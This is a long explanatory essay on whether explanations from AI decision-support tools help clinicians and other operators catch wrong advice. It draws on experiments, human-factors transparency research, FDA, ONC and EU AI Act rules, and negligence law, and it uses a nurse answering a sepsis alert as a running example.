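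The radiologists could probably check more of the AI's argument than the physicians could. It referred to a written history that came with each case, so a radiologist could notice if it left out a symptom. The physicians had only a photograph, without the patient's age. This fits the earlier finding that written explanations helped students more with written problems than with visual ones. The radiologists were also working in their own specialty, while the physicians were diagnosing skin diseases that they rarely got right.

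The studies varied all of these factors at once, so it isn't possible to say how much each contributed. But the studies conflict less about catching errors than about overall accuracy. As far as the results show, neither group of doctors rejected wrong answers more often because of a written explanation. The evidence is thin, though, because the radiologists in the step-by-step group saw only four wrong diagnoses each, and the physicians saw two or three.

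### The pattern across many experiments

In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments, in medicine and elsewhere, that compared people alone, AI alone and people working with AI. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone, by a little under a quarter of a standard deviation. This shortfall was concentrated in tasks that required a decision. Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference.

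In several of the medical experiments, people using AI did worse than the AI alone. Lay people judging moles were right 69.7% of the time on their own and 75.8% with AI, but the AI alone was right 83.3% of the time. Sonographers using AI still made errors five or six days larger than the AI's. In the radiology study, the language model alone did better than every group of radiologists.

Vaccaro and colleagues found that people and AI together did better than either alone when the people were more accurate than the AI to begin with. They suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. This is discouraging for explanations as a safeguard, because the people who most need help catching a wrong output are the least able to judge the explanation.

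A hospital that has decided to keep a nurse in charge mainly needs to know whether she does better with an explanation than without one. Most of the experiments with clinicians found that explanations had little or no benefit, and no experiment clearly showed that they helped clinicians reject wrong advice.

### What invented cases leave out

Nearly all of this evidence comes from vignettes, which are written descriptions or images of patients whom the participants never meet. Vignettes let researchers give everyone the same cases and control when the AI is wrong, but they leave out most of what a clinician would use to notice a mistake. A nurse treating a man with hip pain, for example, can talk to his wife and take his pulse again. In most of the experiments, the clinician and the AI looked at the same image, so the clinician had no information that the AI lacked. The results may underestimate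 how many errors clinicians catch in practice.

The vignette experiments may also underestimate how much a list of the main inputs helps people notice faulty entries, such as the suspicious breathing rate on the ImmunoScore screen. In a vignette the entries are usually correct, and a participant who doubts one can't check it. Jabbour's clinicians faced a biased model, and the physicians and radiologists faced ordinary misdiagnoses. None of the experiments tested whether clinicians with a SHAP list find more data errors than clinicians without one, though this would be fairly easy to test.

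The proportion of wrong advice was also unusual. The AI in the skin and radiology studies was right about 65% to 83% of the time, so accepting its answer was usually sensible. Most sepsis alerts, however, are false. A nurse may have learned to doubt all of them, and an explanation might help her more by identifying true alerts than by warning her about false ones. Experiments in which the AI is mostly right provide little evidence about whether explanations help in this way.

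Kostopoulou and colleagues list other differences between their first study and a normal GP surgery. The GPs in the study saw one patient after another with possible bowel cancer, but such patients would rarely arrive together in a normal surgery. The GPs also knew that the question was about cancer, and nobody was pressing them to refer a patient or to make fewer referrals. The researchers cite evidence that answers to vignettes approximate real behaviour well, but they do not claim that their GPs would treat real patients in exactly the same way.

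The experiments were also too short to show what happens when clinicians use explanations for months. The sonographers finished each stage after 65 images, and most of the other participants saw 20 cases or fewer. Over several months, a nurse might learn which explanations usually accompany false alerts, or she might stop reading the explanations.

The most important outcome is whether patients do better. Neither Spitzer and colleagues nor the other researchers measured harm to patients, since the patients in their experiments were invented or had already been treated. Trials in real clinics have compared care with and without a risk tool. At MetroHealth, patients got antibiotics sooner when staff saw the sepsis warning. Kostopoulou and colleagues mention a trial in which educational material for GPs, including cancer risk tools, did not shorten the time to diagnosis. But no published trial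 appears to have given clinicians the same model with and without explanations and compared how their patients did.

Such a trial would have to be very large. Suppose 10% of patients with sepsis die, and better explanations would reduce that to 9.5%. Researchers would need about 55,000 patients with sepsis in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They could learn something much sooner by showing the reasons on a random half of alerts, hiding them on the rest, and counting how often nurses called the doctor for patients who turned out to have sepsis and for patients who did not. The system in San Diego already records how nurses respond to each alert, which would provide much of the data.

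## How much information an operator can use while working

In most of the experiments with clinicians, participants only had to judge the case in front of them. But a nurse in an emergency department reads an alert while looking after other patients, and even an accurate explanation doesn't help her if she has no time to read it. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have tested how much information operators can use while supervising automatic systems, mostly in military and industrial simulators.

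### What the system is doing, why, and what it expects

Much of this research uses the situation awareness-based agent transparency model, which Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory published in 2014. An operator's situation awareness involves noticing the relevant facts around her, understanding what they mean and predicting what will happen next. The model has a level of information about the automatic system to support each of these.

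Suppose software plans the route for a convoy of vehicles. At Level 1, the operator sees the plan, which is to leave the main road for a side road and still reach the base by noon. Level 2 adds the reason, a report of fog on the main road. Level 3 adds the predicted outcome and its uncertainty. The side road should take ten minutes longer and has an 80% chance of being clear, but nobody has reported from it since morning. With only Level 1, the operator can accept or refuse the plan. With Level 2 she can check the fog report, and with Level 3 she can weigh a ten-minute delay against the risk of staying in the fog.

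The model predicts that operators will perform better as they see more of this information. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020) reviewed the existing tests in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* and thought it was too early to accept the model. Performance improved as predicted in some cases but not in others. Designers had also interpreted the levels differently, so two experiments on "Level 2" might have shown operators quite different things.

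### Reasons for changing a convoy's route

*Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) reports two experiments on Level 2, each with 60 people recruited through a university in Florida. Each person guided a simulated convoy through three half-hour missions while watching camera feeds for threats and answering questions from a commander. Software called RoboLeader suggested six route changes per mission, two of which were wrong. The commander's messages contained the information needed to spot the wrong ones.

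One group saw only the suggestion. Another also saw the reason for it, such as dense fog. The last group saw both and how old the information was, such as one, four or six hours. Wright and colleagues measured complacency by counting how many of the six wrong suggestions each person accepted over the three missions.

| Shown with the suggestion | Wrong suggestions accepted, first experiment | Wrong suggestions accepted, second experiment |
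|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.25 of 6 | 1.00 of 6 |
| Reason | 1.14 of 6 | 0.90 of 6 |
| Reason and age of the information | 2.65 of 6 | 1.50 of 6 |

In the first experiment, the group that saw the middle amount of information, only the reason, did best when RoboLeader was wrong, as the researchers had predicted. It did significantly better than both other groups. Six of the eight people who accepted every wrong suggestion were in the group that saw no reasons. The benefit was smaller across all 18 decisions, including those where RoboLeader was right. The group that saw only the reason got 15.7 right on average, compared with 14.1 for the group that saw nothing extra and 14.7 for the group that also saw the age, and these differences were not statistically significant.

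Wright and colleagues think the age of the information made the reasons ambiguous. Someone who learns that a fog report is four hours old has to guess whether the fog has lifted, and RoboLeader didn't help with that. *The Effect Of Agent Reasoning Transparency On Complacent Behavior* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017), a related analysis that included eye movements, concluded that people who saw no reasons were probably complacent, while those who saw the most were more likely overwhelmed. If so, the two groups accepted errors for different reasons, which could not be learned from counting those errors.

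However, the added information was only one short fact, the age of a report. The result shows that adding an item people don't know how to use can undo much of the benefit of a useful one. It is weaker evidence for an ideal amount of explanation, because the researchers did not test whether a different extra fact would have done the same harm. The group that caught the most errors also gave RoboLeader the lowest ratings for trust and ease of use, which is another sign that ratings are a poor guide to which display works best.

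In the second experiment, the map showed hazards on the suggested route as well as on the current one. The reasons were also longer, covering each hazard and how much it had counted in the recommendation. The three groups did not differ significantly. People who saw no reasons accepted only one wrong suggestion on average, slightly fewer than the best group in the first experiment. The two experiments used different people, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that seeing the hazards on both routes was about as useful as seeing the software's reasons. This fits the view that operators mainly need a way to check the answer.

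People took longer to use the fuller map. Among those who saw no reasons, a correct rejection took about 11 seconds in the second experiment, compared with 7.5 in the first.

### Results from other experiments

*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) used a more systematic search. It selected 17 experiments from 1,714 search results and sorted them by the operator's task. All came from safety-critical fields, and more than half were military.

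| Operator's task | Experiments | Main result of showing more |
|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject the system's proposals | 6 | Often better decisions, with no change in workload |
| Supervise the system and take over when necessary | 5 | Mostly better awareness and performance, with some exceptions |
| Only watch the system | 6 | Unclear |

The nurse who answers a sepsis alert is most like the people in the review who accepted or rejected proposals, and the results for that group are encouraging. Three of the studies of this task found that people accepted more correct proposals or rejected more incorrect ones when they saw more information, and none found that accuracy got worse. Some people answered faster and others more slowly. Only two of the review's 17 studies found that the added information raised mental workload, and the researchers in one of them attributed this to the extra reading.

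These results call for caution because 12 of the 17 studies used students or other people who did not do the job in question, and one study had only ten participants. In every study, the displays that gave reasons also included everything in the simpler displays, so the results can't show whether an operator would do as well with the reasons but without the status information.

Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues later asked 34 professional ship navigators to interpret information from a system that steers to avoid collisions and grounding (*The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*). Van de Merwe's dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, reports that transparency affected awareness and performance in this kind of task but not mental workload.

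### Licensed crews in a nuclear control room

*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports the most realistic studies, which tested licensed crews in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant. The first two experiments covered small automatic devices, such as controllers and safety interlocks, which can act without the crew noticing. New displays showed each device's activity next to the equipment it controlled. According to van de Merwe and colleagues, crews with these displays responded to faults faster, noticed more deviations from normal and found the work less complex. Their awareness of the situation improved only in the second experiment, when messages named the failed equipment and gave the cause of the failure.

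In the third experiment, software handled the plant's entire startup from cold. Separate screens showed the software's current step, its past and upcoming actions, and any alerts. Skraaning and Jamieson did not find the same benefits. Crews with the extra screens did not reach their goals more often or feel less burdened than crews without them. They also detected fewer deviations and checked the plant less.

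Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the crews could not watch the plant and the software at once, and that the separate screens drew attention away from the plant. That is plausible, but the third experiment changed both the kind of automation and where the information appeared, so it can't show which change was responsible. For a hospital, the cautious choice is to put a model's reasons beside the patient's readings instead of in a separate window.

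### Displays of state and displays of reasoning

In the second nuclear experiment, showing operators the causes of failures seemed to help. The screens that didn't help in the third experiment mostly listed the software's actions, which is information about its state. The nuclear studies therefore don't support the conclusion that operators benefit from seeing a system's state but not its reasoning.

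The distinction between state and reasoning still matters because an operator uses them differently. A display of state shows what the system is doing and whether it has what it needs. For the man with the painful hip, it might read "no blood count yet, score provisional", which the nurse can act on immediately. A display of reasoning might list his fast pulse first among the reasons for his score, which she would have to interpret before acting on it. Information about state is usually quicker to use, and it can show that the reasons are not worth reading yet.

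Some engineers use "transparent" in the opposite sense, for automation that runs so smoothly the operator never notices it. Skraaning and colleagues accept that this can free an operator's attention if the automation fails safely. They also describe MCAS, an automatic function on the Boeing 737 MAX that could push the aircraft's nose down and did not fail safely. Its developers deliberately kept it out of the pilots' sight. Two of the aircraft crashed after faulty sensor readings activated it, killing 346 people. Pilots need to know which automatic functions can move the aircraft and when they are doing so, but they don't need a running account of every function.

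### Time pressure and the number of alerts

The convoy experiments probably understate the effect of time pressure. Participants had 15 seconds to acknowledge RoboLeader's message, but the simulation then paused until they decided, so even those who seemed overwhelmed by the extra detail had unlimited time to think. Hospital work doesn't pause for a decision, and clinicians who used TREWS had little time to look at its list of inputs. The FDA considers whether a decision is time-critical when it assesses whether a clinician can review the basis for a recommendation.

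Making information easier to reach helps, though less when the decision is hard. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (Figliè, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 134 industrial decision-makers used either a dashboard of charts or a chat program that answered questions about the same kind of data. The chat program reduced mental effort overall and saved time on easier tasks, but both advantages shrank as tasks required people to combine more facts. People were not consistently more accurate with either format. The paper suggests combining the two, so people can ask questions and still see the evidence laid out.

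The effect of the number of alerts is harder to establish. Messages in the convoy experiments arrived at a steady rate of about one every 30 seconds, so the results can't show what happens when alerts pile up. If reading the reasons for an alert took 30 seconds, the average nurse in San Diego would spend less than a minute a month reading them, because she gets so few alerts. A nurse who watched the alerts for a whole hospital and received 60 in a shift would spend half an hour of that shift reading reasons.

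The two nurses would probably need different displays. The nurse with 60 alerts would soon learn to read an abbreviated chart, and having fewer words to read would save her time. The nurse in San Diego has time to read more, but she may forget between alerts what the bars on a SHAP chart mean. A plain sentence such as "fast pulse and missing blood count" would suit her better than a more exact display that takes practice to read.

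### Experts and trainees

Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, interviewed 16 American workers, including six doctors, about the AI systems they used. Experienced doctors wanted short signals that they could quickly compare with their own judgement, and long explanations got in their way. Less experienced doctors wanted the reasoning spelled out so that they could learn from it. The systems gave everyone the same explanation, which was too much for the experienced doctors and didn't tell the others enough.

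One radiologist wanted a warning when a scan's quality, such as its slice thickness or image angle, made the software less likely to find a bleed. In a design exercise, he drew up separate explanations for experts and trainees. Another doctor recalled that the tools had been too opaque to learn from during her training, and that she learned to use them only after developing her own judgement by other means.

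This rests on what a few doctors said, and nobody measured whether either kind of explanation improved their decisions. But in the test of AICare, the risk-prediction system described earlier, senior clinicians made more use of the detailed features, so experts may not always want less detail. An expert may need only a glance when she agrees with the output, but want to examine the patient's whole history when she disagrees. A display that starts with a short explanation and expands on request would serve her in both cases.

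Operators differ in working memory as well as expertise. In the second convoy experiment, Wright and colleagues found that people with a smaller working memory accepted more wrong suggestions, although working memory size accounted for only about 8% of the variation.

### When software decides or gives the orders

The doctors in the interviews made the final decision themselves, using the software as what Lee and colleagues call an assistant. For the five bank employees, the software was what the researchers call an arbiter. It approved or refused loans, and the employees had to tell the customers. One loan officer had two customers who were friends in very similar situations. The software approved one and refused the other, and he had no idea why. The employees needed reasons they could pass on, above all what a customer could change to get a different answer. A list of the model's main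 inputs would not have told them that, for the same reason that a nurse can't subtract a share from a risk score.

The remaining five worked in places where software assigned shifts or tasks, or made recommendations that everyone expected them to follow. Lee and colleagues call the software's role "manager". One worker at a restaurant chain wondered why the same colleague was always assigned to the bar. An explanation of one day's assignment could not have answered that, because the question was about a pattern over many weeks.

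All the assistants came from health care, all the arbiters from finance and all the managers from management, so differences between the roles could partly be differences between the professions. But a system can change roles within one job. A sepsis alert is an assistant if the nurse is free to dismiss it, but it becomes more like a manager if the hospital requires a written justification for every dismissal. A recruiting director in the interviews said that departing from the software's recommendation "feels like the decision that needs defending". A nurse who must justify dismissals needs reasons to act on the alert and also information that would support dismissing it, such as a note that the blood count is missing.

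### Rules for aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is trying to write such differences into regulation. It says that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and it sorts AI systems into four levels by their relationship with the person who uses them. Level 0 covers information that plays no part in a decision, Levels 1 and 2 cover systems that assist people or cooperate with them, and Level 3 covers advanced automation.

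Electronics Era's *artificial intelligence and machine learning in safety critical systems* reports that EASA separates "operational" explainability, for end users, from "development" explainability, for the people who build the software. Under this division, a pilot or an air traffic controller does not have to follow the explanation an engineer would need to test the model. Hospitals could likewise give nurses a different explanation from the one they give analysts who check a model against thousands of records.

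These ideas are not yet binding rules. In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, partly in response to the European Union's AI Act. The specifications cover explainability, and their requirements depend on how much authority a system has and how much it affects safety, according to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that public comments closed in March 2026 and that a second proposal will adapt the general framework to particular areas of aviation. The differences between what a pilot and a controller must see will probably depend on that second proposal. EASA also extended its guidance to Level 3 systems in June 2026.

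How much a system should show depends on the time available as well as the system's authority, because two tools with equal authority may leave operators very different amounts of time. AVweb describes FOR-DEC AI, a cockpit system that helps a crew organise information, compare options and identify uncertainty. A crew choosing between two airports an hour away could use all of that help. If another tool warned the same crew 30 seconds before a collision, they would need an instruction and could review a comparison of options only after landing.

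### Before, during and after a decision

Some information works better when operators get it before the job starts. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) gave people an imperfect aid for avoiding ship collisions in a simplified simulation. People followed the aid's advice more and performed better when the instructions beforehand described which features of the situation it used. In a second experiment, displaying the aid's confidence beside each recommendation brought no benefit. The experiments differed in both the content and the timing of the information, so they don't prove that timing made the difference. Still, the first result supports teaching staff a model's inputs during training.

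During the decision, the operator needs to know what has changed since her training. For the nurse, that is the score, a warning if something is missing or unusual, and the one or two readings most worth checking. The convoy experiments are a reason to leave out anything she would not know how to use. If the age of a reading matters, the screen should show an instruction to repeat the measurement instead of the time it was taken, which she would have to interpret.

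The longest explanation should come after the event, when somebody has time to read it. According to Skraaning and colleagues, operators need automation they can understand and predict, while plant owners and regulators need a way to trace how and why a failure happened. The software has to save the record for this at the time of the decision. Suppose the man with the painful hip turns out to have sepsis, and a reviewer asks why the nurse dismissed his alert. By then his blood count will be in the system, so running the model again will give a different score. The reviewer needs the original score of 38, the inputs available at the time, the model version and what the screen showed the nurse when she made her decision.

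## What accountability requires the operator to understand

If the man with the painful hip turns out to have sepsis, the nurse may have to explain to her manager, a lawyer, or the man's wife why she dismissed his alert. American and European lawmakers have tried to make sure that somebody can explain such decisions, mostly by telling developers and hospitals what information to supply. Their rules contain much less about what the nurse herself has to know.

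### What the FDA wants a clinician to be able to review

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a guidance document issued on 29 January, contains the most detailed American list of what an operator should understand. Developers use it to determine which software is exempt from regulation as a medical device. Congress created the exemption in 2016 with four criteria. The software must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings, it must work with ordinary medical information, and it must support a health professional's decision without directing it. Fourth, it must let the professional "independently review the basis" for a recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on it.

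To meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that developers provide:

- the software's purpose, including its intended users and patients
- the inputs it needs, why they are relevant, how to obtain them and how good the data must be
- a plain-language account of the general method, the data behind it and the results of validation, including any groups of patients for whom its performance is untested or varies widely
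- relevant information about the patient in question, including anything unknown, such as missing or corrupted data

An operator needs more than a list of the main inputs. The FDA gives the example of software that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites and disclosed its purpose, users and patients, but the FDA still considers this inadequate. The doctor can't tell which information from the patient's record the software considers or which variables most influenced its recommendation. She also has no details of the validation data, such as the patients' ethnicity or breast density, so she can't judge whether the results apply to her own patients. A SHAP chart could show her the most influential variables and some of the information the software considers, but not the details of the validation data.

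The FDA does not ask for the full rule, however. Developers need only summarise their approach, and machine learning is one of the approaches the FDA mentions. A proprietary model can qualify if its developer supplies enough background. But the FDA also thinks a clinician should be able to understand how the logic applied to her patient. That is easy when software matches a patient to a treatment guideline and hard when it combines 1,000 decision trees. The three detailed examples that pass are all of the easier kind. One matches patients with kidney failure to practice guidelines, another searches clinical studies of cancer drugs, and the third looks at how many steps a day patients with lung disease walk and reports how many days of data are missing, so it is unclear how a complex risk model would pass.

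If software fails the fourth criterion, it counts as a device and the FDA can regulate it. The guidance isn't binding on developers. It also creates no duty for doctors or nurses, so a doctor who uses a device without understanding its method has not broken any rule in the guidance.

Software for urgent decisions automatically remains under FDA oversight, because the FDA thinks a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the recommendation. The FDA gives a sepsis alarm as one example. Software that predicts a cardiovascular event within the next 24 hours also remains under oversight, but software that predicts a more distant event from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test may not. The FDA's review is supposed to replace the operator's when she has the least time to check. That seems sensible, but it protects patients only if the FDA actually reviews the software.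 Hospitals had been using sepsis alerts for years before the FDA cleared the first continuous sepsis monitor in May 2026.

*Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, by the law firm Cooley, calls the FDA's reasoning about urgent decisions controversial. Doctors make such decisions all the time, and the FDA supports its worry about automation bias with a single article from 2004. The experiments with clinicians provide better evidence that people follow wrong advice, but most set no time limit, so they don't show that urgency makes the problem worse.

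### The label on a predictive tool

Since January 2025, a separate federal rule has required suppliers of certified hospital record software to disclose 31 facts, or "source attributes", about each predictive tool they offer. According to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), the information had to be in plain language and available to end users on screen or through a link. It covered the tool's output, its intended and unsuitable uses, and its training and test data.

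Some of these facts could have exposed problems that a list of inputs would not, such as the health-needs score predicting cost rather than need, or people misusing INFLUENCE, the breast cancer tool.

On 28 October 2026, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which certifies record software, published a rule that will end this requirement. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* explains that, from 28 December, the rule removes the source attributes and a related duty to manage the risks of predictive tools.

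ONC explained in the Federal Register (2025) why it proposed the change. Developers had reported that most clinical users lacked the time or technical background to use the information. ONC had no public evidence that any doctor, nurse or administrator had opened it. ONC had once estimated that better-informed choices of sepsis models could save up to $3 billion over ten years, but had found no sign of those savings.

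The first reason is plausible, since clinicians who used TREWS barely looked at its list of inputs. The lack of public evidence is less convincing, because ONC made the proposal less than a year after the requirement began, and hospitals have no obvious reason to publish how often staff open a link. The complaint also came from the companies that had to pay for compliance.

ONC may also have focused on the wrong readers of the label. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) accepts that few clinicians read it at the bedside, but argues that it mainly served the committees that choose and monitor a hospital's software. The American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the requirement, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*. Hospitals can still demand the same facts in their contracts, and Nonalgorithmic advises them to do so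 at purchase and with every update. A large hospital system can probably insist on this more easily than a small rural hospital. ONC may return to AI oversight in its next rule, but Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026) says it is unclear whether new disclosure requirements would follow.

For tools that the FDA does not regulate, the main remaining federal protection is a rule against discrimination. It requires hospitals to make reasonable efforts to find out which tools use inputs such as race, sex or age, and to reduce any resulting risk of discrimination. Here the law does require someone to know a model's inputs, but knowing them may not reveal discrimination. The health-needs algorithm did not use race, so a hospital that only checked whether race was an input would have found nothing wrong.

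### What European law requires for operators

The European Union's AI Act covers the operator in more detail. Most of its duties concern "high-risk" systems, which include many medical devices and tools for decisions about credit or jobs. Four of its articles deal with what people must understand.

| Article | Who has the duty | Who benefits | What the duty is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | The developer | The organisation using the system | Supply instructions that cover its purpose, accuracy, known risks and input data, and help users interpret its output |
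| 14 | The developer | The person overseeing the system | Design it so that she can understand its abilities and limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output, and override or stop it |
| 26 | The organisation using the system | The person overseeing the system | Give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support |
| 86 | The organisation using the system | A person affected by a decision | Explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements |

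Article 14 comes closest to stating what the operator should know. It requires developers to enable her to understand the system's "relevant capacities and limitations" and to stay aware of automation bias. It doesn't require that she be able to follow the system's whole decision rule or that she get a list of the main inputs, although under Article 13 the instructions should describe any features for explaining outputs where these are relevant. A nurse who knew what her sepsis score predicted, how often its alerts were right and when to distrust it would have much of what Article 14 calls for.

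Article 26 also requires that the overseer have authority and support, which no explanation can supply. A nurse who understands that a score is unreliable but needs a manager's permission to dismiss it doesn't have effective control over the decision. Neither article sets a minimum share of errors that the overseer must catch.

Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that an amendment in force since July 2026 delayed these duties until 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as credit and recruitment, and until 2 August 2028 for products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by those dates will generally fall under the rules only if their design changes significantly, so a hospital could keep using an old sepsis model for years without having to follow them.

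The amendment also softened a general duty to train staff. Organisations used to have to ensure that staff knew enough about AI, but now they must take measures to support that knowledge, according to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Organisations that use high-risk systems will still have to ensure that the people overseeing those systems are competent.

It is less clear whether Article 86 applies yet. It lies outside the part of the Act that the amendment postponed, so on a plain reading it has applied since 2 August 2026. But the right it grants depends on the definition of a high-risk system, which is in the postponed part. The article also covers only uses listed in Annex III, which include software for emergency patient triage but not medical devices in general. A patient might therefore have a right to an explanation if software ranked him in the triage queue,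 but not if a sepsis alert influenced his treatment.

### What the affected person must be told

European data protection law gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union explained what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check suggested that the customer might not pay. The customer wanted to know how the credit agency had reached that result.

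The Court ruled that the agency had to explain, in a concise and intelligible form, the procedure and principles it had actually applied to the customer's data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result. If the agency believed that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it had to give the disputed information to the authority or court, which would decide how much the customer could see.

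The formula would help someone check the agency's model, but the Court rejected it because a customer could not use it. The ruling therefore doesn't support the idea that affected people need to understand the whole rule. A SHAP chart might not provide what the Court suggested either, because it doesn't show how different data would have changed the result.

This right mainly concerns decisions that a machine makes alone, but adding a person to the process does not always remove it. In 2023 the same court held that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The rule probably does not cover a nurse who examines the man and forms her own view. If she called the doctor for every score above 37 and never for a lower one, it would be harder to argue that she had made the decision.

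Before the nurse acts, she needs to know about a missing blood count or a doubtful pulse reading. Afterwards, the patient or his wife may want to know whether software played a part, what the nurse considered and whether a mistake in his record affected the result. Knowing the share of alerts that are correct across the hospital would not answer any of those questions. The nurse may not be able to answer them all herself, which is another reason for the hospital to keep the original score and its inputs.

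### Following or rejecting advice in a negligence case

A patient who sues a clinician for negligence generally has to show that the clinician failed to act as a reasonably competent professional would have, and that this failure caused harm. Courts have decided few cases about clinical AI, so lawyers mostly reason from older law.

In 2019 the legal scholars Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen examined how American law would probably treat a doctor who receives advice from an AI. The table shows the cases in which the patient is harmed.

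| The AI's advice | Was it right for the patient? | What the doctor did | Is she likely to be liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard care | Yes | Rejected it | Yes |
| Standard care | No | Followed it | No |
| Unusual care | Yes | Rejected it | No |
| Unusual care | No | Followed it | Yes |

In Price, Gerke and Cohen's analysis, a doctor who gives standard care is protected from liability whether or not the AI was right. Her safest course is therefore to use AI only to confirm what she would have done anyway, which gives up most of the benefit of a model that can detect things she can't. They expected this to change if following AI advice became part of standard care.

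The doctor's understanding of the model doesn't appear in the table. A court judges whether her treatment was reasonable, not whether she could have explained the software. But her knowledge can affect what counts as reasonable. American courts have often allowed makers of drugs and devices to meet their duty to warn patients by warning the doctor, so she may be expected to know a tool's stated limits. If the manufacturer warned that scores from the first hour were unreliable, she would have difficulty defending a decision based on one.

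A score of 38 does not by itself make the nurse negligent for dismissing the alert, particularly if most alerts are false. A lawyer would probably ask whether a competent nurse would have called the doctor about a 70-year-old man who had a fast pulse and had been confused since morning. She could defend the dismissal more easily if she had noted that the blood count was missing and had checked his pulse again after giving him a painkiller. Arguing that the model is usually wrong would be a weaker defence if she had ignored what his wife told her.

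Professional regulators expect similar reasons. The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license American doctors, advised in 2024 that doctors should be ready to give a rationale for following an AI's suggestion and to document their reasons for departing from one. Both recommendations concern the doctor's decision, not how the model works.

In 2021 Kevin Tobia and colleagues asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor who had received an AI's advice on a drug dose. When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged the doctor more favourably if she accepted the advice than if she rejected it. When it recommended unusual care, rejecting the advice did not similarly improve their judgement of her. This suggests that jurors may be more tolerant of doctors who follow unusual advice than the legal analysis implies.

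In a 2025 experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, American adults read about a patient who was suing a radiologist for failing to see bleeding in the brain. If an AI had also missed the bleeding, 50% sided with the patient. If the AI had detected it and the radiologist had disagreed, 73% did. But when people also learned how often the AI raised false alarms, only about half sided with the patient. In a similar case about lung cancer, learning the error rate made much less difference.

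These participants read short descriptions and did not hear expert witnesses or discuss the case with other jurors, so the percentages are a rough guide at best. They still suggest that a record of false alarms can matter to the operator's defence as well as to her decision. They also point to a danger for patients, because clinicians who believe that disagreeing with an alert will look bad in court may order tests to protect themselves, even when they have good reason to think the alert is false.

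A hospital can be liable as well as the clinician, both for its employees' negligence and sometimes for its own, such as failing to maintain equipment. In Europe, a revised directive on defective products clarifies that software is a product. A court will be able to presume a defect if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. Member states must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products sold after that date.

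### Blame without control

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish thinks responsibility often falls on the wrong person, and in 2019 she described operators of automated systems as "moral crumple zones". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that operators can likewise absorb the blame for an accident, even when they had little control over it, and so protect the technology and the company behind it.

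One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light on the control panel had gone out, which showed only that the system had sent the command to close the valve. The operators thought it meant the valve was closed, and they then reduced the supply of emergency cooling water. Many accounts focused on their mistakes, although the panel had given them misleading information.

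Elish's other main example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched itself off, and the pilots lost control of the aircraft. They made serious errors, but automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand at high altitude, and it returned control to them when the situation was already difficult.

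The nurse with the sepsis alert has some of the same problems. Other people chose the model, set the cut-off for alerts, designed the screen and decided how many patients she would look after. If she forwards every alert to the doctors, they may complain about the interruptions, and if she dismisses one that was right, her name will be next to the dismissal in the log. A more detailed explanation could make her position worse, because the hospital could point to the list of inputs and argue that she had all the information she needed, even if she had only ten seconds to read it.

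Elish chose her examples to illustrate the idea, so they can't show how often operators are unfairly blamed. The comparison with pilots also has limits, because a nurse can usually examine her patient and ask for help. Even so, the examples are good evidence that a person can be at the controls without having the information or the time to use them well.

### Oversight that people may be unable to provide

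In 2022, Ben Green, who studies government use of algorithms, reviewed 41 policies that required people to oversee public-sector algorithms. Some prohibited fully automated decisions, some required that officials be able to overrule the algorithm, and others required "meaningful" human involvement. Green argued that all of them relied on abilities that people mostly lack. In earlier studies, people had often failed to notice an algorithm's bad advice, and had also overruled its good advice.

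Green argues that such policies can be worse than having no policy, because an agency can defend a faulty algorithm by pointing out that a person makes the final decision, and that person then takes the blame when something goes wrong. He proposed that an agency be required to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that its form of oversight works. The public should be able to review that justification before the agency goes ahead.

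Later experiments with clinicians mostly support Green's doubts, including Jabbour and colleagues' experiment with a deliberately biased model. But people do sometimes overrule a machine on a large scale. Nonalgorithmic describes WISeR, a trial in which AI helps decide whether Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people, will approve treatments in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests. Clinical staff reviewed the rest and approved more than half of them, which raised the total to 84%.

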